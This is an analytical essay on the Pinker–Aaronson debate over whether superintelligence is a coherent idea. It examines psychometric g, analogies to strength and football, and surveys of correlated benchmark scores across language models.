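A limit on intelligence just above the human level would be a strange coincidence unless evolution had pushed the brain up against it. Aaronson's point about birth canals and energy budgets suggests that other obstacles stopped evolution long before that, and a computer in a data centre faces none of them. (Cross put the brain's power consumption at about 20 watts.) Aaronson wrote that if the quality that set history's geniuses apart goes up to 10 in humans, it could well go up to 11 or 12 in a machine, as had already happened in Go and other strategy games.

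Cross objected that brain size is a poor guide to intelligence. Einstein's brain was smaller than average, though parts of it were larger, and Neanderthals apparently had bigger brains than we do. Milk and Cigarettes, who had argued with Aaronson about the no-free-lunch theorem, quoted another passage from Hofstadter, about a computer that becomes very slow when more than about 35 people use it at once. Nobody can fix this by finding the number 35 in the computer's memory and changing it to 60, because the number isn't stored anywhere. It results from many design decisions. Hofstadter thought the same was true of short-term memory, which holds about seven items. If a gene specified the number seven, a single mutation could have raised it to eight or fifty.

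These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can improve a mind by turning up one setting, and they count against careless talk of scaling. They are much weaker against Aaronson's argument, which requires only that some better design be possible. An engineer can change a machine's structure as well as its size. But the argument doesn't establish how hard the better design would be to find.

A reader called Ilio raised a different doubt, arguing that nobody can be superintelligent at tic-tac-toe because the game is too simple. Ilio suspected that Go might have a ceiling too, because AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game without studying human play, mostly makes the same moves as the best humans. Perhaps, Ilio suggested, everything else people do with their minds also has a ceiling not far above us. Another reader, F3et, replied that the professionals they knew did see superintelligence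 in Go programs, which now beat top players who start with a two-stone advantage, something nobody had imagined. Ilio answered that a team of top professionals would still come much closer to winning than a team of dogs.

Both could be right about Go. But Ilio's doubt would support Pinker's argument only if people could reach the limit of possible skill in nearly every subject, as a careful child can by learning to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Mathematics and medicine are full of problems that people have failed to solve, so there is clearly room to do better than we do.

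### Nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners

In his last contribution to the thread, Pinker accepted that it is foolish to say what a technology will never do, but thought it equally foolish to extrapolate from imagination while ignoring costs and benefits. People in the 1960s predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners. We don't have them and almost certainly never will, he wrote, "not because it's physically impossible", but because they would be very hard to make and of doubtful use.

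Pinker also questioned the idea of surpassing humans at "everything". Even one task, such as driving, had turned out far harder than he expected, despite huge investment. Engineers had made progress by working on that particular problem, not by building an AI with a high IQ. He asked Aaronson to multiply this difficulty by the number of tasks in "everything", and noted that a technique that works for one task is often useless for another. He wrote that nobody will cure cancer by training a network on half a trillion diseases and their cures. He also asked whether "everything" included human aims such as becoming famous, proving one's pet theory right or advancing a religion, and why anyone would pay to duplicate an entire human.

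This position is much more plausible than the one about perpetual motion, but also much weaker. A commenter called Ilay illustrated it well with a "superstrong machine", defined as one that beats people at every physical task. Ilay thought such a machine was possible, since machines can already beat humans at any particular physical task. Nobody has built one because combining all those abilities in one machine is hard and there is little money in it.

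Aaronson thought the disagreement had come down mostly to timing. He brought back his nineteenth-century sceptic, who laughs at the idea of one device for music, calendars and difficult sums. This time the sceptic tells the designers to consider how hard even one of these tasks will be. Aaronson said this would have been excellent practical advice for people starting a century of work, but not an argument that the device was incoherent.

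The reply is fair, but it doesn't answer Pinker's two practical objections, which are not equally good. The objection about benefit works against nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners because an ordinary one already cleans the carpet, and a reactor would add only expense and danger. It might also work against an artificial person who craves fame. But Aaronson had asked about machines that do everything important better than we can, and it is easy to think of customers for those. OpenAI's charter already defined AGI by its ability to do economically valuable work.

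The objection about difficulty is more serious, but it multiplies the effort by the number of tasks, which makes sense only if each task needs a separate solution. If one method can learn many tasks, most of the effort is needed only once.

### Did Pinker change his position?

In the 64th comment, Aaronson wrote that the exchange had made some progress. He said Pinker now explicitly agreed that he would recognise certain things as superintelligence if he saw them, and was merely predicting that they would never exist.

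Pinker's position on recognition changed less between June and July than it seems. In June he wrote that speeding up Einstein might not capture "what anyone would call superintelligence", which suggests he thought people would have trouble applying the word. In July he did say that they could recognise superintelligence. But the term he had called meaningless in June was "general intelligence", and he never said that no machine could earn the name "superintelligent". The prediction wasn't new either, since his June essay already said there would be no superintelligence, only "better and better gadgets".

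Aaronson's summary also leaves out half of Pinker's view. Pinker thought the word "superintelligence" doesn't refer to any single phenomenon and therefore misleads people who use it to think about AI. He said so again after reading Aaronson's response, in a passage Aaronson quoted near the top of the thread. Someone with this view can accept every point about recognition and still hold it. Later in the thread, Aaronson described Pinker's objection differently, as the belief that working out how to reproduce the brain's computations would take impossibly long and that people wouldn't want to do it anyway. This description fits the vacuum cleaner example well, but it also omits the point about a single phenomenon.

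Pinker evidently didn't think he had conceded. *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI* (2023) quotes him calling the idea incoherent in the same way as a "general machine". He used Superman again to argue that being able to picture superpowers doesn't make them physically possible. He described real intelligence as a set of algorithms for solving particular kinds of problems in particular kinds of worlds. He said that we have, and "probably always will" have, devices that exceed humans at some challenges and not at others.

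That last statement is at least a testable forecast. A machine that exceeded people at every challenge would refute it, whether or not its abilities had anything in common. The "general machine" is a weaker comparison. No machine can both dig tunnels and wash shirts well, because the jobs need different moving parts. But a computer can switch from payroll to chess with the same parts, so information processing is the one area where a general machine does exist, even if people have usually had to write a new program for each job.

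### A bundle with no common cause

Pinker's position is strongest as a claim about causes. In *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), Bill Benzon, who sympathised with the position, suggested that it came from Pinker's years of detailed work on the mechanisms people use to produce regular and irregular verbs. Benzon shared Pinker's discomfort with definitions of AGI that mention no mechanism. He was willing to call intellectual superpowers a coherent idea for the sake of argument, but he thought that we have little notion of how they would work beyond using more computing power.

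A commenter called Brian J put the question to Aaronson most clearly. Suppose machines eventually beat us at everything people do with their brains, such as accounting, poetry, Go, driving and small talk. Brian J asked whether we would then have anything more than machines that are good at a long list of things. The tasks might share some ability that the builders had found and could keep increasing, which would lead to powers well beyond the list. Or they might have nothing in common except that humans do them. Brian J agreed that completing the list would be momentous, even if it took many separate machines, but he thought people would find it much harder to complete if they misunderstood what was involved.

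On this reading, the Superman comparison makes sense. Strength and X-ray vision have no common cause, so making someone stronger brings them no closer to seeing through walls. If intellectual abilities are similarly unrelated, GPT-3's success at extending text gives us little reason to expect a bigger version to do physics. Aaronson had remarked that people from a few centuries ago would think we have superpowers, since we can summon any of several billion people onto a handheld screen. That is true, but it supports Pinker as much as Aaronson, because aircraft, telephones and X-ray machines came from separate inventions rather than from scaling up a general superpower.

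Elena Yudovina added that even with one program that simulates Einstein on physics and another that simulates Machiavelli on politics, something still has to decide which to consult, and that people struggle with this in their own heads. Aaronson called it an excellent question. He expected the parts of an AI to be easier to combine than people, because the parts don't have separate bodies and interests. He also thought someone would eventually build a system that decides for itself whether to answer with text or a picture.

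There was already some evidence that different abilities have a common basis. Aaronson pointed out that GPT could write simple programs though nobody had designed it to, because its training text contained many programs and the same method of prediction worked on both code and prose. A commenter called Keenan found this interesting but not decisive, since writing code and writing prose may overlap a good deal. Another commenter, Sandro, suggested scaling a method that can learn any information-processing task from examples. If such a method exists, Pinker's multiplication fails, because a better learner would improve at many tasks at once.

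On this reading, Pinker has a serious hypothesis about how abilities are connected, but it can't show that superintelligence is incoherent, or even that it won't happen. Someone with a jet pack, an X-ray scanner and a flamethrower has several of Superman's powers without Kryptonian physiology, and would still be dangerous to fight.

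## Does the general factor in human test scores tell us anything about machines?

Psychologists have more than a century of evidence that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and g is the statistic that summarises this pattern. Sarah Constantin based her answer to Pinker on g. As Aaronson summarised her argument, Pinker had himself defended g in print, and g accounts for a large part of the differences between people on nearly every intelligence test and correlates with the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Constantin asked whether g might therefore measure something that would still make sense well beyond the highest level any human has reached.

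The question looks awkward for Pinker because g, the general factor, is short for general intelligence, which he had called meaningless in June. Knowing what kind of number g is helps in judging whether he can defend that claim.

### How to compute g

Suppose a large group of people take four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. (A correlation of 0 would mean that one score doesn't help predict the other, and 1 that it predicts it perfectly.) If we rescale each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean, the four tests have a total variance of 4.

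Next, look for the weighted sum of the four scores that spreads people out the most. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, because otherwise one could increase the spread without limit by choosing bigger weights. Here the tests are all alike, so the best choice is to give each a weight of one half. The variance of the sum includes a 1 for each of the four tests and a 0.5 for each of the twelve ways of pairing one test with another:

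(1/2)² × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) = 2.5

This sum is the first principal component, and it accounts for 2.5 of the 4 units of variance, or 62.5%. If the tests didn't correlate at all, the twelve extra terms would be zero and the component would account for 1 unit, or 25%, the same as a single test.

Anyone can compute a first component from any set of test scores, but its size is an empirical fact about the people who took the tests. People could have turned out to have separate verbal and spatial talents. If two verbal tests correlated at 0.5 with each other, two spatial tests did the same, and verbal scores were uncorrelated with spatial scores, the analysis would produce two equally large components, each accounting for 37.5% of the variance.

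Real scores don't look like that. The blogger Dalliard, in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, gives the example of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery, which has 29 subtests. All the correlations between them are positive, from 0.05 to 0.73. The psychologist John Carroll fitted a model with g and nine narrower factors to these data, and g accounted for 59% of the variance that the tests share, more than the other nine together. (The figure leaves out whatever is peculiar to a single test, so it isn't comparable with the 62.5% above.)

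### Car ratings and pentathlons

Pinker replied that he still defends g for studying how people differ, but thinks it "completely irrelevant to AI". He said it compares humans within the narrow range they occupy and has no theory behind it. In his view, it explains little about how thinking works, except as an overall measure of efficiency, such as how fast nerves carry signals and how much neural tissue someone has. He compared it to *Consumer Reports*' overall rating of a car, or an athlete's total score in the pentathlon. Cars with more powerful engines often have better suspension and sound systems too, and better swimmers are on average better fencers and shooters. But he argued that these correlations don't explain how engines or bodies work, and that imagining a "supervehicle" doesn't help anyone build better cars.

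He is right about the range. An IQ score is a rank. Psychologists set the average at 100 and usually make one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, equal to 15 points. Someone with an IQ of 130 has outscored about 98% of people. An IQ of 200 would be 6.7 standard deviations above average, and on a normal curve only about one person in 77 billion would score that high. That score would tell us how rare the person is, but not what they could do. Horsepower is defined as an amount of work per second, so it applies equally well to a rocket and a horse.

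Chollet has made fun of predictions that future AI will have an IQ of 10,000, which would be 660 standard deviations above the human average. He thinks raising intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, since a ball that is nearly round can't get much rounder. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height but considers most of Chollet's argument wrong. The ball comparison assumes that human intelligence is already near its limit, which is what Chollet needs to show.

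Constantin could accept all this, because her question was about whatever g measures, and a ranking can reflect something real that has a scale of its own. Aaronson mentions that Legg discussed the same question at length in his 2008 doctoral thesis. The formula Legg devised with Hutter has a scale that doesn't depend on how other people score, but does depend on the choice of reference machine.

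Pinker's point about mechanisms is weaker, because his two comparisons work differently. Powerful cars have good sound systems mainly because customers who will pay for one will pay for the other, and fitting a bigger engine doesn't improve the sound. But an athlete who gets fitter will probably improve in several events. Making a mind better at one thing won't help with the rest if g resembles the car rating, but if g is more like the pentathlon, a shared underlying cause may help with nearly everything.

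Pinker guesses that g is "probably a global measure of neural fitness", which makes it like the pentathlon example. The two ingredients he mentions, speed and amount of tissue, are among the easiest things for an engineer to increase in a machine. His account of g therefore supports Constantin's argument more than he seems to have noticed. It doesn't guarantee that the benefits would continue past the human range, just as adding muscle doesn't make a swimmer faster indefinitely.

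The history of IQ scores gives Pinker some better evidence. James Flynn discovered that scores were rising from one generation to the next. Cato Unbound's *I Reject Rousseau* (2007) reports that Flynn also found much larger gains on some parts of the tests than on others, which he took as a challenge to the idea of a unified general intelligence. People who do well on one part of the tests tend to do well on the others, but an increase in g alone can't explain such uneven gains. So even among humans, a correlation between people is an unreliable guide to what will happen when something changes everybody.

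### One cause or many?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi went further than Pinker and called g a myth in an essay that people often link to in arguments about IQ. He made two separate claims in it.

One explanation for the general factor is that mental tests correlate because psychologists design them to. A new test is unlikely to be accepted unless its results agree with those of established tests. Shalizi compared finding a dominant factor in such tests to listing large square numbers and finding that none of them is prime.

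Dalliard answers by citing researchers who tried to measure separate abilities and failed. The designers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery regarded g as a statistical artefact, but their tests still produced a large g. In 1938 Louis Thurstone announced seven independent mental abilities, and Charles Spearman and Hans Eysenck soon showed from Thurstone's own data that they weren't independent. J. P. Guilford proposed as many as 160 abilities and reported that up to a quarter of the correlations between his tests were no different from zero. But Guilford had mostly tested university students, and correlations shrink in a group with a narrow range of ability, much as height matters less to success among professional basketball players than on a school team. When a later researcher corrected for this and similar problems, all of Guilford's correlations were positive.

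Participants in the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart took 42 tests from three batteries, whose developers could not have planned how their tests would correlate with those in the other batteries. All 861 correlations between pairs of tests were positive. Even Jean Piaget's tasks for children, which he devised to study stages of development rather than differences between children, have a strong general factor. In a study of 150 children, scores on 27 such tasks correlated strongly with scores on a standard IQ test, although the sample included extra children with intellectual disabilities, which tends to inflate the correlation.

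This is convincing. Psychologists may well favour tests whose scores correlate, but that doesn't explain why people who wanted uncorrelated tests couldn't make any.

Shalizi's other claim is harder to answer. He argues that positive correlations will produce a general factor whether or not they have a single cause. The idea goes back to the psychologist Godfrey Thomson. Suppose each mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. With four such tests, the first component will account for about 62.5% of the variance, as before, even though these minds have no general ability.

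In a second hypothetical population, one general ability accounts for half the variance in every test, and the other half is specific to each test. The correlations are again 0.5. Nobody could tell from these scores which population was which. Shalizi used the first population to show that the correlations can't establish a single cause, not as a realistic picture of the mind.

Dalliard replies that the case for g has never depended on the correlations alone. The psychologist Arthur Jensen wrote a book assembling evidence from genetics, brain physiology and reaction times. Dalliard also cites a study by Wendy Johnson and her colleagues, who computed a g from each of the three batteries in the twin study and could not statistically distinguish the three g factors. He argues that if g were just an average of the abilities a battery included, different batteries should give different results.

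Johnson's result is weaker evidence for a single cause than it looks, because Thomson's model predicts something very close to it. In the example with 100 small abilities, any battery of fourteen tests will draw on nearly all of them, so the total scores on two such batteries would correlate at about 0.93. Jensen's physical evidence matters more, since a link with reaction time at least suggests something about the brain as a whole. Dalliard also separates the question of whether people can be ranked on one scale from the question of what in the brain produces the ranking, so he and Shalizi disagree less than their titles suggest.

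Neither of these views settles the debate about AI. Even if g has a single cause, such as the efficiency of neurons, someone would still have to identify the corresponding property in a machine and show that it has the same broad effect. The effect might also level off, because making a brain faster stops helping once something else limits its performance.

Even if the general factor in human test scores has many causes, that would not rule out machines going far beyond the human range. Thousands of genes affect how much milk a cow gives, yet farmers have increased the yield several times over with selective breeding and better feed. Making a network larger might likewise improve many small abilities together, even if no one has found a single ability that underlies them all.

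### What is the IQ of GPT-3?

Pinker wrote that it makes no sense to ask what the IQ of GPT-3, DALL-E or AlphaGo is. If superintelligence meant very high IQ scores, he argued, it had been around since the 1970s. A few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person, and old-fashioned AI programs could "trounce us" at vocabulary questions, analogies and puzzles about patterns of shapes. He added that none of this would help to drive a car or cure cancer.

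He is surely right about digits. He probably exaggerates about analogies, since even GPT-3 only narrowly beat the average college applicant on the SAT's analogy questions, but the digits example is enough for his argument. A person who can repeat fifteen digits backwards is probably good at other mental tasks too, while a program that can repeat a million may be able to do nothing else. A test score predicts other abilities only among test-takers whose abilities are correlated, as they are in people but not in a collection of programs each written for one task.

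This is a good argument against defining superintelligence as a very high IQ, but Constantin hadn't defined it that way. It leaves open what we should think of a single system that learned to do all the tests.

Aaronson was willing, in principle, to give machines an IQ. The test would need adapting for GPT-3, which couldn't see, just as it would for a dolphin, but he thought it a plausible guess that dolphins would outscore cows on any reasonable version. He also pointed to the order in which language models had learned mathematics. They struggled with simple sums at first, then could do sums but not word problems with several steps. By July 2022 they could do those word problems up to high-school level, but not the problems set in elite competitions. Students progress in the same order, which he suggested would be a bizarre coincidence if there were no such thing as mathematical ability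 outside human brains.

Davis answered that it hadn't happened. He said GPT-3 did much worse on problems like (1+7)×3 than on sums of two four-digit numbers. The gap was small in Brown and colleagues' tests, where GPT-3 got about 21% of the first kind right and 25% of the second, but children find the first kind easier. Davis also described a program that could integrate very complicated expressions, as long as the variable was *x* and the only numbers were pi and the integers from −5 to 5. It couldn't handle definite integrals, which students usually learn in the same course.

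Davis's examples show that the resemblance fails in the details. The broad order Aaronson described is real, but part of it comes from the mathematics. Most word problems include sums, so a person or machine that can't add will fail at those problems too.

Some readers in the thread also found that GPT-3's answers depended heavily on how they worded a question. Mateus Araújo had suggested a puzzle in which a man called Jörg watches someone put two balls and then three balls in a basket. The person then secretly removes one, and the question is how many balls Jörg thinks are there. GPT-3 answered two. When another reader, Patrick, made it clear that the three balls were additional, GPT-3 sometimes answered four and sometimes five, the right answer, and gave five a probability of about 55%. Ilay then told it to reason step by step about what Jörg believed, and it got the answer right. People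 also do better when a question is clear, but a psychologist can usually assume that someone who retakes the test a week later will get a similar score. It is hard to assign an IQ to a system whose score depends this much on how the questioner words the test.

### Grip strength and football

Ilay also made the most useful comparison in the debate, between intelligence and strength. For most people, he wrote, strength is close to one-dimensional. Adults are stronger than children, athletes are stronger than couch potatoes, and one could combine measures such as muscle mass and grip into a decent "strength quotient". The quotient stops making sense for unusual cases. It is unclear whether a Paralympic athlete is stronger than a couch potato, or a person stronger than a cow, and there is no point in comparing anyone with a jackhammer. His "superstrong machine" is still conceivable even though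 the quotient doesn't work for these cases.

Constantin and Pinker had treated two separate questions as one. Pinker was right that a quotient that works for humans may be useless for machines, but this has no bearing on whether a machine could outdo humans at everything the quotient summarises. He needed other arguments for his view on that.

Hanania thinks the dispute over g has added to the confusion. In an email exchange he published as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, he suggested to Pinker that ridiculous objections to g had led people to see intelligence as one real quantity, on a single scale that covers other species and machines. That may be true of some people who hold this view, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong.

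In July 2023, a year after the debate, Scott Alexander defended the concept of intelligence by comparing it to physical strength. The title of his essay, *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, is a reply to people who say that worries about AI depend on treating intelligence as a Platonic essence. The "bitter lesson" is the computer scientist Rich Sutton's term for his observation that, in the history of AI, general methods with more computing power have tended to beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem.

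Alexander notes that scores on the verbal and mathematical halves of the SAT correlate at 0.72, almost as closely as grip strength in a person's two hands, which correlates at 0.76. He concludes that intelligence is a useful concept in the way that strength is. He accepts that some of the reasons for the SAT correlation are prosaic, such as that some people get a better education in everything.

Alexander also discusses a top chess player whose IQ is in the 99th percentile. He thinks it is fair to be amazed either that someone selected only for chess has such a high IQ or that the best player in the world doesn't have a higher one. The arithmetic supports him. If chess skill and IQ correlated at 0.5, we would expect a player five standard deviations above average at chess to have an IQ about two and a half standard deviations above average, or roughly 137. That is in the top 1% but not remarkable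 for a professor. So even if machines' abilities correlated just as people's do, we should expect a machine that is spectacular at one thing to be much less impressive at others.

Alexander then extends the pattern beyond people, pointing out that humans do better than chimps, cows and fish on both halves of the SAT, and that GPT-4 does better on both than GPT-2. The animals add very little evidence, because they score zero on any written test, and including enough of them will make any two written tests correlate. This is the reverse of Guilford's problem with university students. The comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-4 is more informative, because both models can take the test.

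His explanation is that brains and neural networks are something like a "giant blob" of thinking material. A bigger, better-arranged blob with more training data will probably do better at a wide range of mental tasks. He thinks this is why chimps are smarter than cows and why GPT-4 is smarter than GPT-2. Pinker had asked for a claim about causes, and this is one, though it is very rough.

The AI researcher Andrew Keenan Richardson replies in *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* with an invented "football quotient", the sum of a player's scores for dribbling, shooting and other skills. It would be a decent measure of footballers, although two players with the same score could have different strengths. It would probably work quite well for basketball players too. Richardson then imagines a football test with a written part and a physical part. Scores on the two would probably correlate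 moderately among American adults, since many people learn the rules by playing. But GPT-4 might be in the 99th percentile on the written part and be unable to take the physical one, while a trained monkey might manage the physical part but would fail the written one.

AI systems have limits besides lacking a body. GPT-4 could do very well on the bar exam, Richardson wrote, but without a long-term memory it couldn't represent a client over several meetings. An agent built to play the video game Minecraft learned to mine diamonds but couldn't build a house, because its vision was so poor. The two halves of the SAT, by contrast, are both written tests that require language, so it is less surprising that scores on them are correlated.

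Richardson argues that g exists in humans because we all have roughly the same design. Nearly everyone can see, remember last week and pick up a cup, so these abilities hardly affect differences in test scores and g mostly leaves them out, just as the number of lungs explains none of the differences between marathon runners' times. But a machine can lack any of these abilities. This is the best reason in the discussion to doubt that human g carries over to machines, and it holds whether g has one cause or many.

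The argument leaves room for a general factor among machines of similar design. Richardson grants that "intelligence" is a useful word for the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but objects to using it to compare GPT-3 with a self-driving car. Developers have since given language models several items on Richardson's list, including vision and tool use, so the car comparison matters less for the systems people now worry about.

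A reader who commented on Richardson's post thought the shared design went deeper than eyes and memory, because all parts of a brain use the same basic kind of neuron and the quality of that neuron varies from person to person. That would explain why g correlates even with reaction speed and shooting accuracy. The reader suspected that the amount of computing power and data might play the same role for AI systems. Researchers can check this idea, unlike Constantin's question about minds beyond the human range, by giving many existing models the same tests and computing a first component from their scores.

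## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

Before anyone computed such a component for language models, Aaronson made a simpler argument that the models were gaining one ability rather than many. He pointed out that they had learned mathematics in roughly the order that students do. He wrote that this is exactly what one would predict if they had started with very little mathematical ability and were acquiring more. He suspected that elite contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad would be next, and models have since mastered competition problems.

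Davis replied that progress in such systems had very little to do with human progress in understanding. His example was a program that could integrate monstrous expressions. There were restrictions on its numbers, but more strikingly, according to Davis, it did not understand what a function was or what it means to evaluate one. Students learn those things well before they learn to integrate.

Guillaume Lample and François Charton trained their program only on symbolic problems, whereas Aaronson was talking about models that learn from all sorts of text, so the example doesn't refute him. But the program was a Transformer, the same type of network as GPT-3, and it had an advanced skill without the elementary ones. If skills do develop together in language models, the type of network can't be the only reason, and the breadth of the training text probably contributes.

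The history of one line of models is weak evidence about whether AI abilities are linked. Each new model was larger than the last or had more training, so unrelated skills could have improved together. Researchers can learn more by comparing many models.

### Surveys of many models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply the statistics of intelligence research to language models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). It used scores from HELM, a large public benchmark. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used scores from Hugging Face, a website that hosts thousands of models and their test results. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison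 and Hashimoto, 2024) used scores from public leaderboards and from some standard tests the team ran itself.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation between tests | Variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | about 58% or more |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | about 75% or more |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | – | nearly 80% |

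Ruan and colleagues report the figure in the last column. For the other two studies, it follows from the average correlation. If *n* tests have an average correlation of *r*, the first component accounts for at least (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the variance, so four tests that correlate at 0.5 give 62.5%. People's scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and twelve such tests would give a little over half. The tendency to be good or bad at everything is therefore stronger in these samples of language models than in people.

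Burnell and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic". They looked for factors, meaning underlying quantities that could explain the correlations, and found that three described the data best. They interpreted these as comprehension (such as answering questions about a passage), reasoning (such as mathematics problems and abstract patterns) and language modelling (predicting text). Together, the three factors account for 82% of the variance. Comprehension and reasoning correlate at 0.51, but reasoning and language modelling correlate at only 0.22.

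Pinker might welcome this result, but the reasoning factor depends heavily on two closely related models, the largest versions of InstructGPT, which score 3.58 and 3.11 on it. The next best model scores 1.04, and 23 of the 29 models score between −0.6 and 0. The two InstructGPT models account for nearly four fifths of the spread, measured by squared scores, so the factor may mostly reflect whatever OpenAI did differently with them. Burnell and colleagues warn that their sample is small and the statistical fit somewhat poor, although another method sorted the tasks into much the same three groups.

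Ilić and Gignac had expected to find a general factor with four narrower abilities beneath it. They took the four from a standard catalogue of human abilities: reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. This scheme broke down, because it gave some quantities a negative variance, which is impossible. A strong general factor and one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading, fitted the scores much better. They estimate that the general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. (A factor leaves out whatever is peculiar to a single test, so this figure is lower than the one in the table.)

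But their 591 models are not independent cases. They started with 3,862, many of them slight variants of one another, and removed near-duplicates partly by comparing the models' names. Many related models must remain. If a sample contained a hundred copies of a weak model and a hundred copies of a strong one, every pair of tests would correlate almost perfectly, whatever the reason for the strong one's success. Scores on the two history tests look a little like this. Their kurtosis, a measure of a distribution's shape, is about −1.6, where an even spread of scores would give −1.2 and two separate clumps would give −2.

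Ruan and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using only base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Their 77 models come from 21 families, each built by one developer in several sizes. The first component is a weighted average of all eight tests, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third emphasises programming. Together, the three account for about 97% of the variance. A separate analysis of models that follow instructions, including GPT-4, gave similar results.

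The disagreement between one factor and three probably comes more from the choice of tests than from the models. Burnell and colleagues included several tests of pure text prediction, which formed their own factor, while the other two studies included none. All three studies found a lot of common variance and some additional structure.

### Why scores might rise together

Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, because both increase with age. Computing power may play the part of age for language models. Within each family, Ruan and colleagues found that the first component follows a simple line:

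S = a + b × log C

Here S is the model's score on the component and C is the computing power used to train it. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore adds the same amount to the score. The values of a and b differ between families because some developers get higher scores from the same computing power than others. The line accounts for more than 90% of the differences in score within a family, even in families that specialise in code or many languages.

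A common cause like this can produce strong correlations without any shared ability. Suppose two tests each correlate at 0.9 with the logarithm of computing power and have nothing else in common. They would correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the correlation would disappear among models with the same computing power. If the tests instead correlated with each other at 0.9, a correlation of about 0.47 would remain among such models, so the tests would have to share something besides computing power.

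It is too early to dismiss the general factor on these grounds. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, it correlates with the number of parameters at only 0.54. If every test correlated with size at 0.54, size alone would produce correlations of about 0.29 between tests, but the actual average is 0.73. However, the number of parameters is a poor measure of training, as Chinchilla showed. The rest of the correlation could come from better text and training methods, which would also be common causes, or from an ability that helps with many tasks, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

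Overlap between the tests explains some of the agreement. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests come from MMLU, and the composite scores for law and ethics and for health correlate at 0.98. The twelve include no test of spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac accept that this probably inflates the general factor, but point out that people's scores on verbal tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. They suggest that part of the remaining gap between models and people comes from more reliable measurement, because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. When they used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63.

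The lowest correlation in their study, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test. This probably reflects guessing rather than two separate mathematical abilities. The average scores on the two sets were 33% and 31%, and a model that guesses on four-choice questions would average 25%. Most of the models could hardly do the questions, so luck decided much of the ranking. A low correlation, like a high one, is therefore not always good evidence of whether two tests measure the same ability.

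The explanation most favourable to Pinker is that developers target the same benchmarks. Hong, Burnham and Bye write in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that developers sometimes train AIs to the benchmark, much as a school might teach to the SAT. A company with more money and better researchers can do this for every popular test at once. Its models would then lead in law, code and mathematics, even if each subject needed its own training data and engineers. The leaderboards would show a general factor, but it would reflect the developer's budget.

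Ruan and colleagues have some evidence against the extreme version of this explanation. They used ordinary benchmarks to predict how well models would do as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. They fitted a formula only to models weaker than GPT-3.5, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's results. Training for question-and-answer tests would not by itself produce success at a different kind of task. But the prediction relied heavily on programming ability, so it is also evidence that a single general score leaves out something useful.

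An experiment could separate these explanations better than any survey. A developer would take two copies of one model and train one further on geometry alone and the other on ordinary text, using the same amount of extra computing power for each. Both would then attempt unpublished problems in law, medicine and planning. If the geometry copy did better at those too, geometry and those subjects would have to draw on something in common. If it improved only at geometry, and repeating the experiment with other subjects gave similar results, the general factor would mostly reflect skills that developers had raised in parallel. A developer could also test for a shared ability by removing a subject from the training text, since a model with that ability should still do reasonably well at the subject.

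Burnell and colleagues' scores allow a crude version of such an experiment, because their sample includes small versions of GPT-3 from before and after OpenAI trained them to follow instructions.

| Model | Comprehension, before and after | Language modelling, before and after | Reasoning, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (2.7 billion parameters) | −2.22, −2.02 | −0.51, −4.00 | −0.57, −0.54 |
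| Babbage (6.7 billion) | −1.38, −1.20 | −0.14, −1.65 | −0.57, −0.58 |
| Curie (13 billion) | −0.34, −0.19 | 0.10, −0.99 | −0.44, −0.49 |

In all three, comprehension improved slightly, reasoning hardly changed and text prediction got much worse. The loss isn't surprising, because training a model to follow instructions pulls it away from its original task of predicting text. But it means that abilities that rise together as models get larger can diverge when developers change something other than size. These models are small and old, and their extra training wasn't in a particular subject, so the comparison can't replace the geometry experiment.

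For Aaronson's purposes, it may not matter much which explanation is right. Unlike Superman's powers, these abilities have a common cause, even if it is only computing power. Someone who wants a model that is better at law, code and mathematics can get all three by spending more on training. The explanation matters more for tasks outside the benchmarks, because a shared ability should carry over to them, but success that depends on separate training for each test may not.

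### One number for each model

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, to compare models over time. Its statistical method, also used for school exams, assigns each AI system an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit the scores. This way, models can be compared without all being tested on the same benchmarks. But the method assumes a single scale and will produce one whether or not abilities really lie on it, so the index itself isn't evidence for a general ability. The evidence comes from how well a single number for each model predicts its scores on individual benchmarks, and from the differences that remain between the predicted and actual scores.

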